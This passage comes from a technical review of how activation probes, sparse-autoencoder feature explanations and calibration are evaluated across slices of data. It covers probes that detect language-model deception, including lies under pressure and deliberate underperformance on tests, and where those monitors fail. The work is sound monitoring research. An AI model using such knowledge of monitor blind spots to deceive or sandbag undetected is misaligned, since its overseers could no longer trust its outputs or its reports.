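| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean of the eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 | 0.918 | 0.991 |

At layer 27, the probe on the largest model does about as well as guessing in every style. Guessing would score between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of samples of this size, and most of the eight scores lie in that range. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, and that this overwrites the cues the probe learned from plain answers.

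Probes trained with four styles had a mean AUROC on the other four of 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the collapse came entirely from narrow training data, but the table suggests that most of the recovery came with the change of layer. On the four styles left out of training, the 27B probe with plain training averages 0.485 at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Varied training then adds 0.062. The 4B probe with plain training also did better in the second experiment than in the first (0.916 against 0.778 on the same four styles), and Kumar explains this kind of discrepancy only for the 27B model.

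A test on plain answers would not have helped a developer choose between the two layers, because the probe scores at least 0.993 on those answers at both layers. The developer would need validation data in several styles. Even then, the average score can be good when the probe does poorly on one style. After varied training, sarcasm has the lowest AUROC of the eight styles on both the 4B model (0.937) and the 27B model. Sarcasm may be harder than pirate slang because sarcastic speakers say false things without meaning to deceive anyone. As with the results by language, AUROCs alone can't show whether one threshold works for every style.

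Kumar also split the positive cases by whether the lie succeeded. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer despite its instructions. The 27B probe's AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for failed ones, and the 4B probe's was 0.998 and 0.999. These similar scores suggest that the probe detects the instruction to lie, whether or not the model obeys it, although similar scores across slices are usually a good sign. Such a probe could still flag that a model is working under deceptive instructions, as Kumar notes, but it could not identify whether a particular answer is false.

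### Matching probes to kinds of deception

A probe trained on one kind of lie may also miss another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B. The team trained each probe on the same factual statements, preceded by either an honest or a dishonest instruction. For the baseline probe, the instructions were simply to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Sixteen other pairs of instructions each described one kind of deception, such as evasion, concealment or made-up evidence, and 34 more varied the general wording. The team tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses.

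The baseline had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which the team chose on validation examples from three of the datasets, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the baseline. When the team picked the best of the sixteen deception-specific probes for each dataset, the mean was 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the baseline.

| Dataset | Baseline | Best-matched probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 |
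| Doubling down on such lies | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 |
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is the most that choosing one of these sixteen probes for each dataset could achieve, because the team picked each winner by its score on the test data. Part of the gain is also luck. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 dishonest responses, so an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.07. If all sixteen probes had a true AUROC of 0.70 and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.83 on average. The real probes often give similar scores, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. To choose the right probe in deployment, a developer would also have to know which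 kind of deception to expect in a conversation before detecting any.

The limit applies only to choosing among these probes. Probes trained on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain much more information than the sixteen probes extract.

Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether matching works when the kind of deception is known in advance. They generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matched probe beat the baseline on 12 datasets and ranked among the top three on 8, compared with the 3 expected by chance if only the 16 probes competed. They say this confirms that developers can reach the upper limit without looking at the test results. That claim is too strong, because the data were synthetic and written for the same 16 categories, and on half of the datasets at least three other probes beat the matched one.

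In another check, the team picked the best probe on half of each original dataset and tested it on the other half, where it ranked first 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The chosen probe's AUROC on the second half would be a fair estimate of how well this kind of selection can perform. But selecting a probe this way requires labelled examples from the target data, and a developer who has those could train a probe on them directly, which worked far better.

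The baseline AUROC of 0.374 is worse than chance, so the probe tends to score honest answers higher than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the baseline probe flagged its truthful answer about a software fault. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe scores truthful answers as deceptive when a role calls for a lie. Kumar found a stronger reversal on examples from MASK, the benchmark that also supplied the pressure dataset, where the 27B probe trained on plain false answers had an AUROC of 0.147. As with the reversals during conversations, a new threshold would not help, but adding such examples to the training data might.

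The same study helps explain why topic made so little difference in Nyoma's test. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and measured how much each setting contributed to the variation in AUROC. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance, and the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. For a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. A breakdown by topic is therefore one of the least likely to reveal a problem in probes trained this way.

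### Where the high-stakes probes are weak

Topic can matter more when it changes what counts as a positive case. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, and serious harm looks different in a medical report than in a stock-price query. The training data were synthetic messages written by GPT-4o. The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on further messages of this kind, but a mean of about 0.916 across six test sets from other sources.

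The synthetic data varied in language, length, tone and type of message. The team trained probes on one variant at a time, such as only German or only angry messages, and found no significant effect on their accuracy on the other variants. Results on these slices did not predict the drop to 0.916. GPT-4o generated all of the data, so the source stayed the same while the declared attributes changed, much as the template stayed the same in Nyoma's test.

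The six other test sets contain chatbot conversations about harmful requests (HH-RLHF), tool-use logs (ToolACE), medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and short prompts that try to provoke harmful answers (Aya Redteaming). McKenzie and colleagues give AUROCs of 0.95 for HH-RLHF and 0.90 for Aya. The other four must average about 0.91, but the paper shows their individual results only in a chart. The mean also gives the set of 86 doctor–patient dialogues the same weight as the set of 2,984 HH-RLHF conversations.

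The team gives three reasons for the weaker results.

- **Noise.** On the mental health posts, the probes often flag very short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?" They also flag long posts about depression that mix alarming phrases with polite or hopeful ones.
- **Missing context.** In ToolACE, looking up a stock price is routine for most users but high-stakes for an agent that supplies live data to traders. The conversation may not reveal this, and the probes miss many such cases.
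- **Unfamiliar kinds of harm.** HH-RLHF and Aya include hate speech, psychological harm and cultural references that the training data covered less well.

Noise only partly explains the results on the mental health posts. McKenzie and colleagues write that they do not know why their probes do worse there than almost all of the language models they tested on the same posts. Unclear labels are an unlikely cause, since two human annotators agreed on 85% of a small sample. On Aya the annotators agreed on only 58%, the lowest of the six datasets, though with an uncertainty of about 21 percentage points. An AUROC of 0.90 on Aya therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels on a question where people often disagree.

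Simple measures of how far the data have shifted would not have predicted the results. Aya is the closest of the six sets to the training data by word frequencies, but the probes' AUROC is lower on Aya than on HH-RLHF, which is much further away. Training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the new source improved the mean AUROC on the four datasets that had spare examples for training, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model.

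Gao's later audit used the same high-stakes data and found that the TPR at a fixed false alarm rate was much less impressive than the AUROC suggested. The ranking of probe designs also depends on the task. On the high-stakes data, probes that average over all tokens did best, and the windowed probe came close only on medical data. On the long attacks in the later Gemini study, the windowed probe did far better than averaging. The difference probably comes from the kind of positive case, since the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, whereas a hidden attack occupies one passage.

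### Crossed slices

Results can look fine on each slice alone but be poor on a combination of slices, as happened with hard negatives in low-resource languages. A crossed slice contains the cases that share two or more attributes, such as sarcastic messages in Swahili.

The number of crossed slices is the product of the number of values for each attribute, so it grows quickly. A developer who records ten languages, eight styles, six length bands and five topics has 2,400 slices. Certifying a 5% FPR in every slice takes 59 harmless cases per slice, or 141,600 in total.

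| Breakdown | Slices | Fewest harmless cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute at a time | 29 | 590 |
| Every pair of attributes | 308 | 4,720 |
| All four attributes together | 2,400 | 141,600 |

The first two totals are lower than 59 times the number of slices because one message can count towards several tables. The ten languages need 590 messages, and those messages can also fill the style, length and topic slices if the developer balances them carefully. For pairs, the 80 combinations of language and style set the minimum. A fifth attribute with two values would double the full breakdown to 4,800 slices but add only 58 pairs. If the developer wants 95% confidence in all 308 pairs at once, each pair needs 171 harmless cases instead of 59, and the total rises to 13,680.

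Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, compared single shifts with combinations of two. Each prompt in their task contains eight nouns paired with eight actions and a block of distracting tokens, and the model must name the action paired with one of the nouns. The model often answers wrongly even though a probe can read the right action from its activations. They therefore built an error detector that gives a low score when the probe assigns high confidence to an action other than the model's answer. Across 16 models, the detector's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was on average 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence.

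On six models, they froze the probe and then changed the vocabulary, the distracting prose, or the amount of distraction (the load). The table shows how far the detector's AUROC was above or below the AUROC of the model's own confidence.

| Model | No shift | New load | New prose | Load and prose | New vocabulary | Vocabulary and prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.206 | +0.108 | +0.184 | +0.133 | +0.171 | +0.103 |
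| OLMo-2-7B | +0.170 | +0.134 | +0.163 | +0.183 | +0.174 | +0.177 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.128 | +0.099 | +0.089 | +0.104 | +0.130 | +0.059 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +0.120 | +0.050 | +0.104 | +0.100 | +0.105 | +0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | +0.080 | +0.040 | +0.053 | +0.069 | +0.041 | +0.091 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | +0.018 | +0.085 | +0.032 | −0.149 | +0.039 | −0.081 |

For every model, the detector keeps its advantage over the model's own confidence when only one shift is applied. On OLMoE-1B-7B, each shift alone improves the result, but both combinations make the detector worse than the model's own confidence. If the effects of new load and new prose added up, the combined figure would be 0.018 + 0.067 + 0.014 = +0.099, but the actual figure is −0.149. Combinations can also turn out better than the sum of their effects. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the effects of new vocabulary and new prose would add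 up to +0.014, but the actual figure is +0.091.

The table has no confidence intervals, and differences of a few hundredths may well be chance, but the gap of about 0.25 for OLMoE is less likely to be. Each figure is a difference between two AUROCs, so a negative one could mean that the probe got worse or that the model's confidence became more informative. Ravulapalli and colleagues did not test the vocabulary and load shifts together, or all three shifts at once. The probe's advantage without any shift was smallest for OLMoE, which suggests that combined shifts deserve most attention where a probe starts out only slightly better than its alternative.

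### Which attributes to cross

These cases suggest that developers should cross two attributes if the two always occur together in the training data, or if there is a specific reason to think that one changes the effect of the other. This rule applies only to combinations that users or attackers can produce, and it is an inference from a handful of studies.

Before applying the rule, developers should count the positives and negatives for every value of every attribute. Nyoma's roleplay examples were all lies and the plain examples were all honest answers, which a table of four counts would have shown before any training. Splitting the results by both format and topic will repeat this problem within each topic until developers add honest roleplay answers and lies in the plain format.

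Under this rule, language is worth crossing with type of negative, because the results by language suggest that one changes the effect of the other. Style is also worth crossing with kind of deception, because sarcasm can change whether a false statement is an attempt to deceive. There is less reason to cross length with topic when the same filler text and harmful passages appear in every length band. For pairs like this, reporting each slice separately is usually enough.

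A poor result on a single attribute is a good reason to test it in combination with others, but OLMoE shows that a good result alone is not enough to exclude an attribute from those tests. Developers should therefore reserve part of the test budget for a few combinations of several shifts, chosen from what users commonly do and what an attacker would try first. If a combination has too few harmless cases to certify its FPR, they should collect more or report the raw counts without claiming a rate.

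## Feature explanations and reconstruction scores by slice

A researcher who trains a probe starts with a property, such as harmful intent, and looks for it in the activations. Other interpretability researchers start with one component of the activations, try to describe what makes it active, and score the description on a sample of inputs. This score depends on the choice of sample at least as much as a probe's AUROC does.

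### Writing and scoring an explanation

The simplest component to describe is a neuron, which is one of the numbers in an activation vector. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often turn to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of many learned directions, only a few of them active at once. In its standard form it computes

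f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and x̂ is a reconstruction of x. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i, which rewards a close reconstruction and keeps most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f gives the strength of one feature, and the feature fires on a token when its entry is above zero.

A single SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to read through. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) instead used language models to interpret the features in three steps.

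1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages on which the feature fires, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a concise explanation.
3. Give a second language model the explanation and other passages, and ask which of them activate the feature.

The third step, detection, uses the explanation as a classifier. The TPR is the share of passages on which the feature fires that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of passages fitting the explanation on which the feature fires. A variant called fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage and tests whether they fit the explanation. In an older method, simulation, the language model predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

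### Neuron 221

Before researchers widely applied SAEs to language models, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. They took neurons from the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model, and read the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia dataset began with a date and described an event. In those from a collection of novels, characters pulled a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket.

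Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Each of these patterns would have looked like a discovery to someone with only one dataset. The annotators also agreed on a pattern in 27 of 33 sets for randomly chosen directions, which nobody would expect to represent anything in particular.

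Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by geometry. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, but what they have in common differs between datasets. The study is dated, since it covers few neurons in one old model and no SAE features, but its advice to test every interpretation on several datasets has held up well.

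### Strong activations, weak activations and near misses

Many researchers have evaluated explanations by showing people only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the explanation fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that this measures only the true positive rate (TPR). Its example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanations "pet" and "animal" both fit all three pictures on which the neuron fires, so both have a TPR of 100%. The precision of "animal" is only 50%, but measuring it requires the other three pictures. Precision alone doesn't identify the right explanation either, because "dog" has a precision of 100% but leaves out the cat.

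An explanation's accuracy on strong activations is also a poor guide to its accuracy on weak ones. Paulo and colleagues scored each explanation on 100 passages where the feature fired, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and on 100 passages where it did not. Explanations written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting passages without the feature, but they lost accuracy on weaker activations faster than explanations written from the whole range, which sometimes became too vague to be useful. A test on strong activations alone would have missed this trade-off, so a report should give the TPR for each band of activation strength.

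Explanations can also fit some languages better than others. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), explanations had an average precision of 0.85 across languages but a true positive rate of only 0.64. They mostly described top examples from one or a few languages and missed weaker activations in others. The pooled score doesn't show whether an explanation such as "words for family members" holds in all the languages or mainly in English.

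### A feature that fires on one token in a thousand

Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens and a researcher must choose between two explanations. The first, "legal language", fits 90% of the tokens where the feature fires and 5% of the others. The second, "names of court cases", fits 70% of the firing tokens and 0.05% of the others. The researcher scores both on a balanced sample of 1,000 firing and 1,000 other tokens, then on a million tokens of ordinary text.

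| | "Legal language" | "Names of court cases" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, balanced sample | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Precision, balanced sample | 94.7% | 99.9% |
| F1, balanced sample | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Firing tokens that fit, per million | 900 | 700 |
| Other tokens that fit, per million | 49,950 | about 500 |
| Precision, ordinary text | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| F1, ordinary text | 0.03 | 0.64 |

On the balanced sample, "legal language" has higher accuracy and F1 than the narrower explanation. In ordinary text, the feature is inactive on more than 98% of the tokens that fit "legal language", and the narrower explanation is far better. Accuracy on ordinary text wouldn't help in choosing between them, because predicting that the feature never fires would be 99.9% accurate.

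The researcher can discover this without labeling a million tokens. With importance weights of 0.002 for firing tokens and 1.998 for the others, the balanced sample gives the same 1.8% precision for "legal language". The method works much less well for "names of court cases", because only about one in 2,000 non-firing tokens fits that explanation. The weighted precision is 100% if the sample of 1,000 contains no such token, but 41% if it contains one.

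Real tests often use even fewer negatives. An explanation that correctly classifies all 100 firing and all 100 non-firing passages could still have a false positive rate (FPR) as high as 3%, the upper 95% confidence bound. For a feature that fires on 0.1% of passages, an FPR of 3% would mean a precision of about 3%. Paulo and colleagues report that a typical SAE feature activates on fewer than 0.01% of passages. At a firing rate of 0.01%, the same FPR would mean a precision of about 0.3%.

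One remedy is to look for negatives that are likely to fit the explanation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests explanations against up to 50 random non-firing examples and up to 50 harder ones, in which a feature with a similar direction fires. Harder negatives show whether an explanation is too broad, just as harmless questions about killing a Python process show whether a misuse probe is too broad. Researchers can't use them to calculate precision in ordinary text without knowing how common such cases are in that text, so they should report the FPRs for random and harder negatives separately.

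### Choosing a metric for rare features

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of whether a metric gives bad explanations lower scores. Both start with the correct labels for a neuron, which mark the inputs that contain its concept. One test randomly deletes half of the positive labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The other doubles the positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A sound metric's score should fall in both tests, and the researchers count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

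Of 18 metrics, five passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the curve of precision against TPR, and intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the feature by the number that do either. When the explanation became too broad, the TPR never fell, and AUROC fell in only 59% of cases. For a rare feature, AUROC barely falls because the extra positive labels barely raise the FPR. If a perfect explanation fits 0.1% of inputs and the number of positive labels is doubled by adding random inputs, precision drops from 100% to 50%. The FPR rises only to 0.1%, so AUROC drops from 1 to 0.9995.

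AUROC fails here partly because of the 0.001 cut-off, since an exact calculation would detect the drop. But nobody could measure a drop of 0.0005 on a few hundred examples, so AUROC still fails in practice. For concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except the TPR could detect the broad explanation.

A good metric can also fail when the sample is biased. In the second test, correlation fell in 99.9% of cases when computed on representative data, but in only 60% when half of the sample came from the strongest activations and half was random. This mixed sample had been a common shortcut in simulation scoring. On neurons whose true function is known, such as those in the output layer of an image classifier, correlation scored 0.877 for ranking correct explanations above wrong ones with representative data and 0.661 with the mixed sample, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing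 scores about 0.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Computing a correlation over all inputs is expensive when people supply the labels. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that labelling a full set of test images for one explanation would cost about $600. A small random sample costs less but may contain no image that fits the explanation, and then the correlation can't be estimated.

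Their solution is importance sampling. A cheap image model first guesses how well each image fits the explanation. They then draw images with probability proportional to

|a × c + 0.001|,

where a is the neuron's activation and c is the guess, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The small constant gives every image some chance of selection. After people have labelled the chosen images, each image gets a weight that undoes the oversampling, so the result estimates the correlation over the full set. This took about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same error.

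Labelling mistakes matter more for rare concepts. The crowdworkers got about 13% of labels wrong. If one image in 1,000 contains a concept, that error rate produces about 150 false positives for every true positive. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the labels with the image model's guess, which cut the cost by a further factor of about five. They evaluated 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations for $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the two improvements.

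The explanations did poorly by this standard. The best of five methods had an average correlation of 0.195 with the neurons' activations, and the others ranged from 0.120 to 0.160. The best method was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations. It also relied on the same image model that guided the sampling and was used in correcting the labels, which may have favoured it. When that model was not used to correct labels, the method still came first on both networks, but by only about 1.2 standard errors on each if the averages are treated as independent.

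All of these neurons came from image classifiers, and Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that SAE features may be easier to describe from strong activations alone. Applying the method to text would require a way to guess, with little compute, which passages fit an explanation. Paulo and colleagues' embedding score, which uses a small model to compare an explanation with each passage, could do this. Sampling by activation strength alone also beat random sampling, but it doesn't favor inputs that fit an explanation and fail to activate the neuron.

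### Changing the corpus and the draw

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the same feature's score changes with the evaluation. They scored SAE features from two language models on general web text (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia and code. They also repeated the evaluation with new random draws of examples and with reworded explanations.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and close to 0 if the scores are mostly noise. They treat values below 0.5 as poor. Purity, the last metric in the table, measures whether strong activations occur only on the described concept.

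| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Random draw | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Wording | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Wording | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

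Averages hide most of this variation. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora, while the scores of individual features moved up and down. An average may be enough to judge an SAE as a whole, but it doesn't help a researcher find the ten best-explained features for monitoring or steering a model.

New draws from the same corpus changed the scores about as much as a change of corpus did, so a large part of the instability in the corpus rows must be sampling noise. Each corpus had 320,000 tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire only about 32 times. Some of the instability may also be Bolukbasi's effect, with features that mean one thing on Wikipedia and another in code. A low ICC can also mean that the features differ little in how well their explanations fit, in which case even modest noise reorders them.

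The corpus also determines which features receive a score. Van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples per feature, which excluded 51% of the Apertus features. Paulo and colleagues had the same problem in 2024 with an SAE of about 131,000 features. On one web corpus, 15% of its features never fired in 10 million tokens, compared with only 1% on the Pile. An average explanation score therefore leaves out the rarest features, and a report should state how many are missing.

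These effects are large enough to undermine comparisons between SAE designs. For detection scores on Apertus, the choice of corpus accounted for 50% of the variance and the SAE design for 11%. The study used one layer per model, one scoring model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact shares may differ in other settings. As a minimum, it proposes reporting the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explaining model and at least one measure of stability.

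### Reconstruction scores

An SAE also needs a score for how faithfully it reproduces the activations. One common choice is the mean squared error between x and x̂. Another is the variance explained, one minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance of the activations. A third, the loss recovered, measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remains when x̂ replaces x. Any of these scores, averaged over web text, may not hold for chat, other languages or long contexts.

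*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, reports reconstruction scores by language for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct SAEs trained on 2,000 task prompts per language. On one task, the mean squared error was 0.136 in English and 0.798 in Chinese, almost six times as high. The two languages look nearly the same on variance explained, which was 0.9996 in English and 0.9965 in Chinese. The training prompts totaled only about 300,000 to 420,000 tokens per language and covered a narrow set of tasks, so the gap may differ in public SAEs trained on general web text.

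SAE reconstruction can be even less accurate on chat. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied an SAE trained on a base model to the chat version of the same model, where it explained only half of the variance on 549 test items. This may be partly because the SAE was applied to the model's last layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studied a different type of language model, found that SAEs from a base model worked well on the instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest. Some features can still be useful when reconstruction is poor. In the first study, changing the identified features altered the chat model's behaviour in all 30 test cases.

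Other shifts reduce reconstruction quality less. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained SAEs on sequences of 1,024 tokens and found an error only 12% higher near the end of 8,192-token documents. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports high loss recovery both on Wikipedia text and on a mixture that was 35% chat, though a single score for the mixture could hide a weaker result on the chat portion. Reconstruction scores require no labels, so developers can compute them separately for chat, each language and each length band with little more compute than it takes to run the text through the model.

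## Calibration curves, overall and by slice

A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation wants to know how likely it is to be harmful. The probe's score gives that probability only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the conversations it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Calibration depends on how common harmful conversations are, and they are usually far more common in test sets than in real traffic. A score of 0.9 that is accurate on a balanced test set can correspond to a probability below 1% in real traffic.

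### Drawing the curve

A calibration curve compares scores with outcomes on labelled cases that played no part in training.

1. Sort the cases by score and divide them into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of cases.
2. For each bin, calculate the mean score and the share of cases that are positive.
3. Plot the share against the mean score, with a confidence interval for the share and the number of cases in the bin.

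The points of a calibrated probe lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. The table shows invented results for a probe on 1,000 chat messages, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Score range | Messages | Mean score | Positives | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 12 | 2% (1.1–3.5%) |
| 0.2–0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 30 | 20% (14–27%) |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 35 | 35% (26–45%) |
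| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 55 | 55% (45–64%) |
| 0.8–1 | 50 | 0.90 | 40 | 80% (67–89%) |

All five points lie below the diagonal, and none of the intervals contains the mean score. The probe is overconfident on these messages because fewer of them are positive than its scores imply.

Researchers can summarise the curve with two numbers, a slope and an intercept, when there are too few cases to fill the bins. They fit a straight line that predicts the log-odds of a positive outcome from the log-odds of the score, where the log-odds of p is logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A calibrated probe has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the scores are too close to 0 and 1. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) prints the slope and intercept beside each curve. Its logistic regression had a slope of 1.02 and an intercept of −0.01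 without any correction, while a small neural network had a slope of 0.83 and an intercept of 0.19.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |observed share_b − mean score_b|.

For the chat messages, this is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.068.

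Errors within a bin can cancel out. If half the cases in the top bin score 0.82 and are all positive, and the other half score 0.98 and are 80% positive, the mean score and the observed share are both 0.90. The ECE also gives little weight to rare high scores. The top bin contributes only 0.005 of the 0.068 ECE, even though a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 raises alarms only on cases in that bin.

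Sampling error makes the ECE positive even for a perfectly calibrated probe. Such a probe would have an average ECE of about 0.018 with the bin sizes in the table, and nearly 0.06 with a tenth as many cases. Small slices therefore tend to look worse calibrated than large ones, so comparing them fairly requires the ECE that a perfectly calibrated probe would get with each slice's bin counts.

The choice of bins matters less when there is plenty of data. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested seven models that accept images and text. They asked each model whether an input was safe and used the probability of the answer "unsafe" as the score, so these are prompted classifiers, not probes. On test sets of 2,037 and 4,031 inputs, their main comparison of ECEs was almost the same with 10, 15 or 20 bins of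 equal width, or with 15 bins containing equal numbers of inputs.

The same study shows that a low ECE doesn't make a score useful. A constant score of 0.403, the share of unsafe inputs in the training data, had an ECE of 0.022 on one benchmark and 0.026 on the other. No scoring method in the study's main comparison had an average ECE that low, even after calibration. But a constant score can't separate unsafe inputs from safe ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

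The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the mean squared difference between the score s and the label y:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (s_i − y_i)².

If every case in a bin has the same score, the bin's Brier score is (observed share − score)² + observed share × (1 − observed share). The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures how mixed the bin is between positives and negatives. For the chat messages, the Brier score is 0.098, with 0.007 from miscalibration and 0.091 from mixing. A constant score equal to the prevalence of 17.2% would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score of 0.142.

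Miscalibration is often a small part of the Brier score, so a good score doesn't show that the probabilities are right. The Brier score also depends on the test set's class balance. In the kidney study, a version that weights both classes equally got worse for every model after standard recalibration. That version favours probabilities near 50%, as does an ordinary Brier score on a balanced test set. A report should show the curve, the ECE and the Brier score together and state the prevalence they apply to.

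### Good ranking with bad probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same. For example, squaring a calibrated probe's scores turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25, so the probe is no longer calibrated even though its AUROC hasn't changed.

Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, use a language model to estimate how much each known fact, such as a patient's age, changes the log-odds of an outcome. They add these contributions to a base value that reflects how common the outcome is. For one stroke patient, the contributions sum to 4.24. With a base value for a prevalence of 1%, the estimated probability is 41%. With a base value of zero, which they suggest when nothing is known about prevalence, it would be 98.6%. They note that the base value doesn't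 affect AUROC.

Choosing a classifier by the quality of its probabilities can also select one that ranks examples poorly. Weng and colleagues picked the wording of the safety question that gave the lowest cross-entropy loss on training data. For two of the seven models, the chosen wording had a training AUROC of 0.432 and 0.366, worse than guessing. It made more mistakes than a typical wording but fewer high-confidence ones, which the loss penalizes most.

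Developers can repair calibration after training by fitting a curve on separate labelled data. The most common method is Platt scaling, which computes

p_cal = σ(a × logit(p) + b).

The factor a spreads the scores out or pulls them together, and b moves them all up or down. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) recommends log-odds as the input because this leaves already calibrated scores unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, but it needs more data, and in the kidney study it seemed to overfit a small validation set.

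Recalibration with an increasing curve can't make a probe better at separating positives from negatives. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. In its tests, temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE of two fine-tuned detectors, but their FPRs on hard negatives stayed at 38.3% and 47.0% because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. Platt scaling can move scores across 0.5, but this has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold.

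### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Suppose a probe is calibrated on data with prevalence π, and the prevalence in deployment is π′. Let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the frequencies of a score s among positive and negative cases. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a case with this score is positive:

p / (1 − p) = [f₁(s) / f₀(s)] × [π / (1 − π)].

If only the prevalence changes, the first factor stays the same and the second becomes π′ / (1 − π′). Taking logarithms and subtracting gives the correction

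logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π′) − logit(π).

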